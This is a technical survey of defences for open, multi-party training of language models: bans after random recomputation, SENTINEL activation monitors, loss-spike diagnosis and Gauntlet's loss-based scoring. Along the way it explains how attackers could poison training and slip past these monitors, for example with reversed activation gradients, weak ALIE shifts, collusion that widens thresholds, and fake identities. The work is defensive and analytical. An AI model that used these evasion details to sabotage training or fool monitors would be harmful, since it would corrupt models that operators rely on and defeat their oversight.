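| 6 | 15 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 14 | 25% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 23% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 20% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 11 | 16% | 6.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 10.0 |

All seven attackers are banned after about 37 steps on average, and each has sent about 18 false gradients by then. Gorbunov and colleagues reported that in their experiments with seven attackers, the bans were usually complete within 150 steps. In another test, with 31 attackers among 64 peers and four validators, the bans took 100 to 150 steps, whereas the same arithmetic gives about 50. An operator should therefore measure the time to a ban in a trial run rather than rely on the formula.

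### Why bans change the slowdown

Without bans, the attack adds a term of the order δσ²/ε⁴ to the number of steps, where ε is the target gradient length. For BTARD, Gorbunov and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed is of the order

LΔ₀/ε² + LΔ₀σ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²).

Δ₀ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and L is again the limit on how fast the gradient can change. The last term is the attack's contribution, which now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴. Each attacker gets roughly n/m false gradients accepted before it is banned, so δn attackers can spoil about δn²/m steps in total. This total doesn't grow with the length of the run, so the spoiled steps matter less in longer runs.

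The table compares the two formulas for ten peers, one of them an attacker, and one validator. It sets L, Δ₀ and σ to 1 and ignores constant factors.

| Target gradient length ε | Slowdown factor without bans | Slowdown factor with bans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.01 |

The factor of 10.1 is an upper limit for a run so short that a few spoiled steps make up most of it. The attack has almost no effect on a run trained to high accuracy.

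Because the attack term contains n², an operator should add validators as the run grows. With 100 peers, 10 of them attackers, the attackers could spoil about 1,000 steps if there is one validator and 100 if there are ten. Validators contribute no gradients while they check, so one validator among 16 peers takes up 6% of the compute and two take up 12.5%, whether or not anyone attacks.

The theorem's conditions are much narrower than the experiments. It uses a plain average and allows attackers to be at most 10% of the peers who aren't validating, which means one attacker among 16. In the proof, a vote limits the harm per step. If more than half of the peers report that a combined slice lies too far from their own, everyone repeats the averaging. Another version uses clipping but requires all peers to know how many attackers are active at each step, which Gorbunov and colleagues call unrealistic.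 Both versions assume that extreme gradients are rare, which the researchers note is false for language models such as BERT. Their proofs for noise with many extreme values cover only convex losses. The formula is good evidence that bans stop the damage from growing with the length of the run, but it doesn't guarantee a particular slowdown for a language model.

### The experiments of 2022

In the main CIFAR-10 test, 7 of 16 peers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them. With the smaller clipping radius and one validator, training recovered from sign flipping, huge random vectors, false labels, delayed gradients and IPM. Recovering from ALIE required a second validator. Three robust aggregation rules, run on a trusted server without bans, failed against most of the attacks. When only 3 of the 16 peers were attackers, one validator was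 enough at either clipping radius.

Gorbunov and colleagues then trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, on 16 machines with one validator. When 7 of the machines turned malicious, some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered much faster than training from scratch would have reached the same loss. In the 64-machine test, the damage from sign flipping peaked about 20 steps after the attack began, and the run matched the loss of an unattacked run after about 150 steps.

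These results are encouraging, but the language-model tests left out ALIE, the one attack that had needed a second validator. The larger test also covered only two attacks, with one run of each.

### Attacking only now and then

An attacker that cheats only occasionally stays in the run longer but doesn't get more false gradients through on average, because a check exposes it only if the checked gradient is false. In the 16-peer example, each false gradient initially carries a 1 in 27 risk of a ban. If that risk stayed constant, the attacker would have an even chance of sending 18 false gradients without being banned, whether it sent them in consecutive steps or spread them over 25,000 steps.

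Gorbunov and colleagues tested attackers who cheated at every tenth step. These attacks lasted ten times as long but did less damage at their peak. One validator was enough to counter all of them, even with weak clipping.

An intermittent attacker can choose when to attack. It can work honestly until gradients are small and then attack together with its accomplices, or wait for the last few steps, when the model has no time to recover. An operator can respond by keeping a checkpoint from before the end of training, comparing its loss with the final model's and, if necessary, training for a few hundred more steps.

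The published seeds and hashes also make it possible to check old updates, provided someone has saved the model from that time. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, studied this kind of audit for fine-tuning that a customer pays someone else to do. If k of N recorded steps are false and an auditor rechecks s of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(N−k, s)/C(N, s),

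where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the chance is 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten.

Auditors can improve these odds by concentrating on steps where the loss or the size of the update was unusual. Xia and colleagues found that this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the cheat had altered the learning rate. But steps where the cheat had skipped the update mostly looked normal, and in one case where none stood out, the targeted audit took 38% longer than a purely random one.

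### When honest recomputations disagree

BTARD compares hashes, and a hash changes completely if even one bit of the gradient differs. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that results can differ between kinds of hardware, and even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently. LambdaClass's *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* mentions the same obstacle for Psyche, an open training network designed so that selected nodes recompute other nodes' work.

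In BTARD, a rounding difference could lead an honest validator to accuse an honest peer, and the other peers, recomputing on their own machines, might disagree about which of the two to ban. Every machine in the 16-peer ALBERT test had the same Nvidia T4 processor. An open run could also admit only one type of processor with fixed software, but that would exclude many volunteers.

**Getting identical results on all hardware.** *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that performs additions in the same order on all hardware. With RepOps, training a one-billion-parameter model took about 60% longer. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used RepOps to train a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens (word fragments). Anyone can replay any step of that run exactly, even on a different type of processor, but training on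 48 Nvidia H100s was 5.2 times slower than with optimised PyTorch code. RepOps is therefore usually a poor choice for an operator concerned only with slowdown, because it slows training more than most attacks would.

**Allowing a tolerance.** Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, instead measured how much honest gradients differ between processors and rejected only gradients that differed by more than that. Their method detected every attack they tried, including stale updates and skipped parts of a batch, and auditing a random sample of the training increased compute by 14.3%. Like Xia and colleagues, they studied a single hired provider rather than a group of contributors.

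Banning peers after one failed check works badly when the check relies on a tolerance. In a run of 25,000 steps with 16 peers and one validator, each peer faces about 1,560 checks. Su and colleagues found that their method wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest work on average when they reused its limits across different data and hardware. At that rate, if errors are independent, 58% of honest peers would fail at least one check. The operator could require two failures before a ban, but attackers would then get about twice as many false gradients through.

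Attackers can also avoid a ban by staying within the tolerance. Suppose the check accepts any update within 5% of the correct one, measured by length, and 40% of the peers are attackers. They can shift the average by at most 2% of a typical update's length, compared with up to 40% in one pass of centred clipping. If the noise in each update is ten times as long as the true gradient, a 2% shift still cancels a fifth of the progress at every step.

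Which cheats a check catches also depends on how it measures the difference. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), a validator reruns part of a worker's training and compares the resulting activations with the worker's by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this check on its own would accept activations ten times too large.

### Checking pseudo-gradients

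When contributors exchange a pseudo-gradient every 30 steps, a validator has to rerun all 30 to check one. This doesn't raise the share of compute spent on checking, because the validator skips 30 steps of its own work. But bans take longer, because each round now lasts 30 steps. If it takes 37 rounds to ban all the attackers, that is 0.15% of a 25,000-step run with an exchange at every step. If the same run exchanges only every 30 steps, it has 833 rounds, and 37 rounds are more than 4% of the run.

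The validator also needs the exact state from which the contributor started. Adam keeps two running averages per parameter, and if contributors carry these over between rounds, each contributor's averages are different and must be sent to the validator. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the averages take up 576 gigabytes at four bytes per number, far more than the roughly 2 gigabytes of a compressed update. Resetting Adam at the start of every round would avoid the transfer, but the operator would have to test whether it slows training.

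*SciCheck* (2026) describes a check that would suit pseudo-gradients. The trainer commits to the start and end of each segment of training and to the batches it used. The verifier then reruns randomly chosen segments and measures how far its result is from the committed one, relative to how far the model moved during the segment. In a collaborative run, a segment would be one contributor's round, and the distance moved would be the length of its pseudo-gradient.

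The draw must be unpredictable here as well. *SciCheck* uses randomness that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. *Training Witnesses* (2026) derives the draw from a hash that includes the committed record. An operator who does this should also include in the hash something the contributor can't know beforehand. Otherwise an attacker could make tiny changes to a harmful update until the draw resulted in no check.

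To save work, a validator could rerun only a few of the 30 steps, if contributors commit to the model after each one. However, an attacker can compute 29 steps honestly and put all the harm into the remaining one. Rerunning three random steps would catch the harmful step only 10% of the time, although its large size should make it easy to spot.

Verde settles disputes over long computations by repeating only a small part of them. Two parties who disagree publish hashes of their intermediate models, and a referee finds the first point where these differ. The parties rerun the stretch leading up to that point with more frequent hashes until they reach a single training step, then a single operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only that operation. Arun and colleagues calculated that with 20 checkpoints at each stage, the parties rerun less than 6% of the training.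 The method needs only one party to be honest, but both parties' machines must produce exactly the same results when they run the same computation.

### Honest majorities and fake identities

In BTARD, attackers can't make a false accusation succeed by outnumbering honest peers, because each honest peer repeats the calculation and decides for itself. BTARD still needs an honest majority, because clipping fails without one, and so does the rule that lets any peer remove another if it leaves too. If 12 of 16 peers were attackers, four of them could use that rule to remove all four honest peers, leaving eight attackers.

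Bans also achieve little if an attacker can return at once under a new name, so Gorbunov and colleagues proposed a probation period. A newcomer computes gradients and publishes their hashes as usual, but the other peers leave its gradients out of the average until it has passed T random checks. With 16 peers, one validator and T = 10, this takes about 160 steps. An honest newcomer wastes that work too, but 160 steps is only 0.6% of a 25,000-step run.

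Probation leaves attackers little to gain from splitting one computer between several identities. If an attacker computes half of the gradients for each of two accounts, each account has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten checks. If the attacker computes all of the gradients for one account, that account is certain to pass. Attackers can still support slightly more accounts with the same hardware, because when they validate an accomplice they can approve its work without recomputing it. Gorbunov and colleagues also limit the number of newcomers on probation to half the number of trusted peers.

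A patient attacker can rejoin after every ban by going through probation again. If it passes T checks to get in and is caught at the first check after it starts cheating, it spends about 1/(T + 1) of its time attacking, or 9% if T is 10. The number of spoiled steps then grows with the length of the run, and the convergence rate above no longer applies. Gorbunov and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their defence against fake identities as a heuristic. They suggest setting T high enough for the model to recover and make some further progress before a banned attacker can return.

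Some paid schemes require a deposit instead. In *PoGO* (2025), participants lose their deposit if they publish inconsistent data or refuse to provide data for a check. Su and colleagues also rely on deposits. If a cheat saves $1 by faking a gradient and has a 1 in 27 chance of getting caught, a deposit of more than $26 makes cheating unprofitable on average. That won't deter a saboteur who will pay $26 for every 27 or so harmful updates, so an operator who fears sabotage has to base the deposit on the damage those updates could do.

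## Watching for attacks with statistical monitors

Recomputing a message shows whether it was correct, but takes too much compute to do for more than a sample of messages. A statistical monitor checks every message by comparing it with a running average of earlier ones, though the result is less certain. Checking every message suits pipelines, where a harmful message goes straight into another contributor's computation. Dolatabadi and colleagues, at the company Pluralis Research, built SENTINEL to do this. They estimate that duplicating all the work instead would catch every attack but halve the training speed.

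### How SENTINEL works

SENTINEL places trusted verifier nodes between the stages, and every activation and activation gradient passes through them. Verifiers don't need graphics cards, so they cost about $0.15 an hour each, compared with $1.21 for a worker. The operator has to run the verifiers, as well as the first stage and the last two, where an attacker could falsify the data or the loss.

For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of the messages. It works like momentum: the mean of each step's messages enters with weight 1 − β, where β was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for activation gradients in the main test. The verifier measures how far each new message lies from the previous average in four ways:

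- **Mean absolute difference:** the average gap between matching entries.
- **Normalised Euclidean distance:** the average squared gap after rescaling both to the same mean and spread.
- **Sign flip ratio:** the share of entries whose signs disagree.
- **Sliced Wasserstein distance:** how differently the values are distributed, estimated along random directions.

Exceeding the limit on any one of the four measures triggers a flag. In a test with mixed attacks, the final loss was 3.83 with all four measures, 3.88 with the mean absolute difference alone, and between 6.3 and 10.3 with any of the others alone. When the verifier used no memory of earlier steps and compared messages only with the current step's mean, 77% of the workers it banned were honest, and the final loss was 6.25.

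The limits come from the distances of messages accepted over the past 100 steps. The verifier flags a message if its distance differs from the median by at least k times the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. With percentiles of 0.9 and 1.1, a median of 1.0 and a k of 1.5, it accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3. If the distances of honest messages followed a bell curve, this k would flag about 4% of them, so SENTINEL keeps adjusting k to hit a target false-alarm rate. In the main test, the targets were 0.01% for activations and 0.1% for activation gradients.

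Each flag counts as one violation, and five violations lead to a ban. A message a hundred times over the limit brings an immediate ban. A worker that sends 100 clean messages in a row has one violation removed, but this forgiveness rule works only if false alarms are rare. If false alarms are independent and affect 0.1% of an honest worker's steps, the worker lasts about ten million steps on average before a ban. At 1%, the average falls to about 900 steps.

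Once a verifier flags a message, later verifiers ignore everything computed from it, so that they don't flag honest workers for inherited errors. In the backward pass, earlier stages receive the running average of past gradients instead of the real ones. A flagged attacker therefore wastes one pipeline's work for that step but does little direct harm to the model.

### Which attacks it caught

The main test used the same set-up as the pipeline experiments with delayed messages. In it, 128 workers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the Llama 3 type on web text for 5,000 steps. Each stage open to attackers had two among its eight workers, and a quarter of all attackers were active at once. All workers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 steps.

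The detection score below is the F1 score, which combines the share of banned workers who were attackers (precision) with the share of attackers who were banned (recall). It is 100% if the monitor bans every attacker and nobody else.

| What attackers sent | Detection score | Average steps to a ban | Final loss with monitor | Final loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | – | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
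| **Activations** | | | | |
| Zeros | 100% | 6.5 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Random values | 100% | 6.5 | 3.83 | 7.78 |
| ALIE-inspired noise | 100% | 6.5 | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| All signs reversed | 100% | 6.4 | 3.82 | 4.11 |
| Original plus noise | 88% | 14.6 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| **Activation gradients** | | | | |
| Ones | 94% | 1.0 | 3.82 | 10.63 |
| Random values | 100% | 1.0 | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| ALIE-inspired noise | 88% | 211 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
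| All signs reversed | 0% | never | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 30% of signs flipped | 0% | never | 3.94 | 3.93 |
| 10% of signs flipped | 0% | never | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| 1% of signs flipped | 0% | never | 3.99 | 3.98 |

The attacks that would have ruined the model mostly ended within about ten steps. A ban normally takes five violations, so an average of 6.5 steps means the monitor flagged the attackers almost from their first false message. Delayed messages were similarly easy to detect. The ALIE-inspired attack is much cruder than real ALIE because it replaces the whole message with random noise of a plausible size.

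The monitor never caught reversed or randomly flipped activation gradients in this test, probably because activation gradients vary around zero from batch to batch, so their running average is also close to zero. An honest value and its reversal are then about equally far from the average. If the average is 0.01, for example, an honest value of 0.80 is 0.79 away and its reversal is 0.81 away. Activations usually have a stable, non-zero average, which makes a reversal obvious.

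The results for random flips are hard to explain. Flipping 1% of the signs at random should remove only about 2% of the signal, yet it did more harm than reversing all of them. The attack code may have done something the description leaves out, so an operator should repeat this test before relying on the exact figures.

On another dataset, the monitor did respond to the 1% flips, but the results were worse. The reported percentages imply that it banned 29 honest workers and four of the 24 attackers.

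### What an undetected attack costs

Dolatabadi and colleagues' results for activation gradients don't support their claim that attacks which escape detection have a negligible effect on training. The undetected attacks raised the final loss by 0.07 to 0.17. When they repeated two other settings with five random seeds each, the final loss varied by only 0.004 and 0.008.

Clean runs of different lengths give a rough price for such a gap. The same model on the same text ended at a loss of 3.821 after 5,000 steps and 3.347 after 30,000. Six times as many steps therefore lowered the loss by 0.474. If the loss falls by equal amounts each time the number of steps doubles, the extra training needed to close a gap is

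6^(gap/0.474) − 1.

This gives 31% more steps for reversed gradients, 89% for the 1% flips, and 59% for the ALIE-inspired gradients, which the monitor caught too late. Loss curves usually flatten, so these estimates are probably somewhat high for a 5,000-step run and too low for the same gap later in training.

The 30,000-step runs provide little evidence on whether the gap grows when a group reverses gradients from start to finish. Half of the workers in each stage open to attack were malicious, but only one attacker acted in each round, with a randomly chosen attack, and the monitor catches most of the attacks in the mix. The 0.6-billion-parameter model finished within 0.01 of a clean run on all three datasets, while a smaller model with 0.25 billion parameters finished 0.02 to 0.10 behind. Nobody has published a long test of sustained gradient reversal by a group, which is the test operators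 most need.

The convergence theorem doesn't rule out the possibility that a persistent attack could stall a run while a clean run kept improving, either. Its bound on the squared gradient has one part that shrinks as training continues, but the other part, set by the largest undetected change, does not shrink.

The proof also has a gap. It shows that a sufficiently small change to a message goes undetected, but then assumes the converse, that any undetected change must be small. Reversing a gradient is a counterexample, because the change is twice as long as the original message and still goes undetected.

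Random recomputation could close this gap with little extra computation. If validators recheck 1% of activation gradients, a worker who reverses every one is caught after about 100 steps on average. The check can use a generous tolerance because a reversed gradient is so far from the correct one. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling as a complete defence because some attacks wreck a model within a few steps, but the monitor handles those attacks well.

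The monitor has to check gradient direction between stages, because a reversed activation gradient also reverses the parameter gradients of every earlier stage in that pipeline. A direction check on the parameter gradients would therefore flag honest workers at those stages.

### Collusion, adaptive attackers and larger models

When three of every eight workers were attackers, the monitor worked well as long as no more than 60% of the attackers acted together. Above that share, false alarms rose sharply.

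Colluding attackers could also exploit two of SENTINEL's rules. If the monitor flags more than half of a stage in the same step, it treats this as a natural change in the data or the model, accepts the messages and updates its average. Three attackers in a stage of eight would therefore need only two honest workers to be flagged alongside them. The monitor also adds every accepted distance to its history. Colluders who make up more than a quarter of a stage could move the 75th percentile by sending slightly larger deviations each time, and might gradually widen the limit. The published tests don't cover either attack.

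The adaptive attacker in those tests knew the method and kept its own running average. It sent old averages shifted towards a fixed target, with a little noise added. SENTINEL caught every such attacker, and the loss stayed near 3.82 instead of rising to 7.78. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an attack that pushes the loss to 7.78 is blatant, and an attacker who really knew the method would reverse gradients instead.

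SENTINEL also needs a warm-up period without attackers. When Dolatabadi and colleagues switched detection on early, it found the attackers but also flagged many honest workers, and precision settled only after about 1,000 steps. An attacker who took part in the warm-up could presumably make false messages part of the baseline. They suggest that the operator first train alone on one complete pipeline, then admit the public. In their example, the operator supplies 40 of the final 320 workers.

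Every stage must also keep an honest majority. In the experiments, a fixed number of attackers per stage ensured this. If attackers are instead placed at random, with each worker having a 25% chance of being one, a run with 16 stages of eight workers has about an 86% chance that at least one stage lacks an honest majority. Keeping that risk below 1% would take 60 workers per stage, according to the paper's formula.

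Detection was less reliable in the larger tests:

| Test | Attack | Precision | Recall | Final loss | Clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters, 64 workers | noise added to activations | 0% | 0% | 3.738 | 3.723 |
| 1.2 billion parameters, 64 workers | noise added to activation gradients | 0% | 0% | 3.805 | 3.723 |
| 4 billion parameters, 176 workers | mixed attacks on activations | 95% | 69% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

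The monitor caught added noise in most of the smaller model's tests, so operators can't assume that limits tuned on one model will work on another. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the monitor had 100% recall but only 37.5% precision against delayed activations. Banning everyone in the stages attackers could join would have scored the same, because attackers made up 37.5% of those stages.

In a more realistic trial, 128 workers on separate rented machines trained for 2,500 steps, and each batch took a random route through the stages. The monitor banned no honest workers but missed between a quarter and a third of the attackers. Random routing makes a missed attacker more harmful, because a single one can contaminate every verifier's averages, and the verifiers may then flag the whole stage as malicious.

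### Telling an attack from an ordinary failure

Large runs have loss spikes without any attackers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the training of a language model with 375 billion parameters on its developers' own cluster. Its spike detector compares each loss with recent history:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of recent losses from their median. The detector counts a z above 5 as a spike. If the recent median is 0.90 and the typical distance is 0.01, a loss of 1.00 gives a z of 6.7. The detector found 376 spikes in pre-training, including those in stretches the team later discarded. Half of the spikes in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer. An operator who treated every spike as sabotage would make hundreds of false accusations. The length of the gradient gave almost no warning, because it rose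 only in the last ten steps before a spike, and that rise may have been part of the spike.

The optimiser can cause loss spikes on its own. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), spikes followed periods in which Adam's estimate of gradient size had decayed, and making that estimate adapt faster reduced them. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites an earlier finding that replaying the same batches from different checkpoints (saved copies of the model) did not reproduce the spikes, so bad data alone does not fully explain them.

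Hardware faults are rarer but harder to trace. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, reported 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption in a job on about 32,000 processors at Meta. They traced all 37 to seven machines, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million.

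*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes a monitor that first looks for signs of corruption and then runs a definitive check. The monitor slowed training by 0.86% and found 18 incidents in 35 million processor-hours. At that rate, a run on 800 processors would have one incident about every 100 days. Several failures in the same step would therefore be suspicious, even among volunteers' machines, but a software bug should be ruled out first. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that hash checks meant to catch defective processors also exposed bugs that let copies of the model diverge.

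Replaying the run on trusted machines narrows down the cause:

| Test | Unstable optimiser | Bad batch | Faulty machine or attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the same batches from the last checkpoint | spike usually returns | spike returns | spike disappears |
| Replay them from a much earlier checkpoint | spike usually disappears | spike may return | spike disappears |
| Recompute the suspect's message | matches | matches | differs |

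The first row assumes that the harm began after the checkpoint. If an attacker had already damaged the saved model, the spike may return even on trusted machines. One clean replay isn't conclusive either. In the K2-Horizon run, training spiked again in five of six attempts to get past one point.

These tests can't separate a faulty machine from an attacker. Salpekar and colleagues run identical training on suspect machines and compare the results, but a malicious volunteer can behave correctly during such a test. A faulty machine can pass too, because some faults appear only at certain temperatures, voltages or workloads, as *LLM-PRISM* explains. A good record doesn't rule out a fault either. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* points out that healthy hardware can develop defects during a run. The operator should exclude the machine in either case. The cause matters only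 for deciding whether to let it back in and whether to keep its deposit.

### Excluding, rolling back and replaying

Most loss spikes don't justify a rollback, or returning to an earlier checkpoint and training again from there. *K2-V2* (2025), which covers the predecessor of K2-Horizon, describes rolling back only for wide spikes that threatened the run. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a milder response, in which the system skips the update when the loss spikes, mixes that update's data into later batches, and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists.

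A rollback is worthwhile if repeating the lost steps takes less time than recovering from the damage. In Gorbunov and colleagues' 64-machine run, for example, recovery took about 150 steps, so going back 250 steps would have taken longer.

If a rollback is necessary, the operator should choose a checkpoint from before the first suspicious message, which may be much earlier than the alarm. Attackers sent the ALIE-inspired gradients for an average of 211 steps before a ban. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, as in the K2-Horizon run, the newest one would often include some of the damage. The operator therefore needs several old checkpoints, each with the optimiser's running averages, and a log of each worker's distances from the average.

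The operator has to remove suspected workers before the replay starts, or they can attack it again. Automatic rollback can also stall a run. K2-Horizon's monitor resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times because the loss kept spiking soon afterwards, and the run moved on only after rolling back to an earlier checkpoint. Its developers deliberately set no limit on retries, since repeated failures alert an engineer. In an open run, an attacker who could cause a spike before each new checkpoint could exploit this to stop all progress without damaging the saved model. A safer rule is to allow two or three automatic attempts, then go back to an earlier checkpoint and replay with trusted workers only.

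If that replay succeeds, the operator can readmit the others in groups. With 16 suspects and one attacker who always attacks, halving the group each time finds the culprit in four replays. An attacker who behaves well during the replays will escape this search, so the operator should also keep the suspects' original messages and recompute a sample of them.

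## Scoring updates by their effect on the loss in open runs

A defender can also measure whether an update helps, without checking how the contributor computed it. In Gauntlet, which Lidin and colleagues built for their 1.2-billion-parameter run and reused for Covenant-72B, a validator applies one contributor's pseudo-gradient to a copy of the model and checks whether the loss falls. Contributors can therefore use more data or better settings than the standard software does, and their machines don't have to produce identical results, as exact recomputation would require.

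Scoring updates by their effect on the loss predates open language-model runs. Zeno, the 2018 forerunner of *Zeno++*, scored every update at every step on a few fresh examples, subtracted a penalty for the update's length and averaged only the highest-scoring updates. In a test with 20 workers, 12 of whom reversed their gradients, it was the only rule that avoided divergence. The attackers were the majority, so they would have controlled a majority vote or a median, but Zeno tests updates on data instead of comparing them with one another. The operator still has to guess how many updates to discard.

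### How a contributor gets into a round

Gauntlet's basic measurement is

loss score = F(x) − F(x − βΔ),

where F is the loss on a small random sample of training data, x is the current model and Δ is the contributor's pseudo-gradient. The test step β is smaller than the run's learning rate, because a single update is noisier than an average of fifteen. Lidin and colleagues found that larger test steps ranked contributors inconsistently.

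Even so, the same contributor's score varied widely from one round to the next. The order of contributors within a round was more reliable, so Gauntlet uses only the order. In each round of the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validators scored five randomly chosen contributors, ranked them and fed the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The resulting ratings can be used to compare two contributors even if they were never scored in the same round.

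A rating alone would reward people who copy good updates. Gauntlet therefore assigns each contributor its own data for the round and tests whether the update lowers the loss more on that data than on a random sample. It scores a pass as +1 and a failure as −1, and keeps a running average, μ. If an honest contributor passes 70% of the time, μ settles at about 0.4, while a copier's μ stays near zero. The final score is the rating multiplied by μ. This test catches people who skip the work, but a saboteur can train on the assigned data and then make the update harmful before submitting it.

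Cheaper checks cover many more contributors in each round, always including those currently in the top group. The update must arrive within a short submission window and have the right format. The contributor must also report two values from each block of its model's parameters, and the validator computes a synchronisation score:

average gap from the validator's own values / learning rate.

The run's final sign step moves every parameter up or down by exactly the learning rate, so this score roughly counts how many steps a contributor has fallen behind. The limit is 3. But steps in opposite directions cancel out, so if the signs were random, a model 14 steps old would still score just under 3 on average. An attacker could also report up-to-date values and send an old gradient. Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it to 24% of its earlier value.

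The 15 contributors with the highest final scores get equal weight, and everyone else gets zero. Participants then normalise the 15 updates, average them and keep only the signs.

### How three attacks would score

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an honest update would lower the loss by 0.012 if the loss fell in a straight line, but curvature offsets 0.002 of that decrease. Making the update ten times longer multiplies the straight-line decrease by 10 and the offset by 100.

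| Update | Straight-line gain | Curvature cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Sign-flipped | −0.012 | 0.002 | −0.014 |
| Honest, but ten times too long | 0.120 | 0.200 | −0.080 |
| ALIE with z = 1, at first | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| ALIE with z = 1, after the model has drifted | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

At first, the ALIE update scores as well as an honest one. If its shift is unrelated to the gradient's direction, a single update does no more harm than an honest worker's noise. The harm builds up only because colluders repeat the shift, and scoring each update separately doesn't detect the repetition. Once the model has drifted far enough, the true gradient points against the shift, and the colluders' scores start to fall.

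Sampling noise can hide that fall. Suppose each score has a random error of 0.004, independent for each contributor. A flipped update would almost never outrank an honest one, but the ALIE update in the last row would outrank it 36% of the time. The validator would need about 72 scores for each contributor before the gap of 0.002 was three times the noise in the gap. If it scores 5 of 25 contributors per round, that takes about 360 rounds. If the colluders weaken the attack until the gap is 0.0002, it takes 36,000 rounds, which is longer than the 1.2-billion-parameter run.

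Using four times as much data per score would halve the noise and cut those waits to a quarter. Scoring all contributors on the same sample should also help, because some of the noise would then affect them equally. The published algorithm instead draws a separate random sample for each contributor.

The oversized update scores very badly in the table, and Lidin and colleagues expected badly scaled updates to score poorly. But their algorithm reduces an update to its signs before scoring it, so an honest update multiplied by ten would score the same as the original. Protection against oversized updates therefore has to come from normalisation. In a run that scores updates at full size, modest exaggeration can raise the score, as when tripling the honest update in this example raises it from 0.010 to 0.018. Such a run should bring updates to a common length before scoring them.

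### Two runs that finished

The 1.2-billion-parameter run lasted 20,000 rounds and accepted anyone who registered. Lidin and colleagues compared the resulting model with one of about the same size that they trained centrally with AdamW. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and they scored within half a percentage point of each other on two further tests.

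These results don't rule out a considerable slowdown. The central model trained on 120 billion tokens, while the open run's contributors processed an estimated 100 to 200 billion. At the upper end, the open run would have used 67% more data to reach the same quality.

Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 contributors over the run. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates at any one time, and Gauntlet admitted 16.9 of them, with a cap of 20. The other seven or eight included contributors who failed a check, sent poor updates or ranked too low, but there is no published breakdown. This run scaled updates relative to their median norm instead of using a final sign step.

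The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, the model scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. *ImportAI 449* (2026) described the model as one people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

Both runs produced usable models with strangers taking part, which is a real achievement. But they may not have faced a determined saboteur, so finishing is weak evidence that they could resist one. Also, nobody trained the same 72-billion-parameter model on the same data without strangers, so a slowdown of, say, 20% could have gone unnoticed.

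Two other large runs over the internet admitted only approved contributors. INTELLECT-1 trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 14 machines, and it scored 32.7% on MMLU. Psyche Consilience trained a 40-billion-parameter model, which scored 24.2%. The models differ too much in size and training for these scores to be evidence about security. With vetting, the organiser knows who is behind each account, so a ban lasts and one person can't easily hold several places. It doesn't protect against faulty processors, and an approved contributor can still turn hostile.

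The practical difference may also be smaller than it sounds. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* priced the hardware that Covenant-72B expected from each participant at $240,000 to $320,000. A saboteur could rent the hardware, but would have to do useful work to reach the top group before attacking from inside it.

### What gets past the scores

A single bad update can arrive before its sender's score falls, and Lidin and colleagues admit that malicious behaviour may also escape the scoring altogether, as in the weak ALIE example. Their simulations don't measure either risk. The ratings correctly rose for a simulated contributor that trained on twice the usual data and fell for one that lagged three rounds behind, but neither contributor was trying to do harm.

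A contributor's score can take more than one round to fall, because admission depends mainly on past scores. If a validator scores 5 of 25 contributors at random, a trusted contributor who turns hostile has an 80% chance of getting each update into the average unscored. Even after a bad score, the contributor's good rating takes time to fall.

Zeno avoided this by scoring every update before averaging, and the same approach looks feasible for a large model. At the published Covenant-72B settings, each contributor processes about 11.8 million tokens in a 20-minute round. Scoring an update needs only a forward pass, which takes roughly a third of the computation of training on the same text. A validator with one contributor's hardware could therefore score 20 updates on 100,000 tokens each in a little over a minute, plus the time to load the updates. That would lengthen each round by about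 5% if all other work had to wait. Scoring would stop flipped updates but not a weak ALIE attack.

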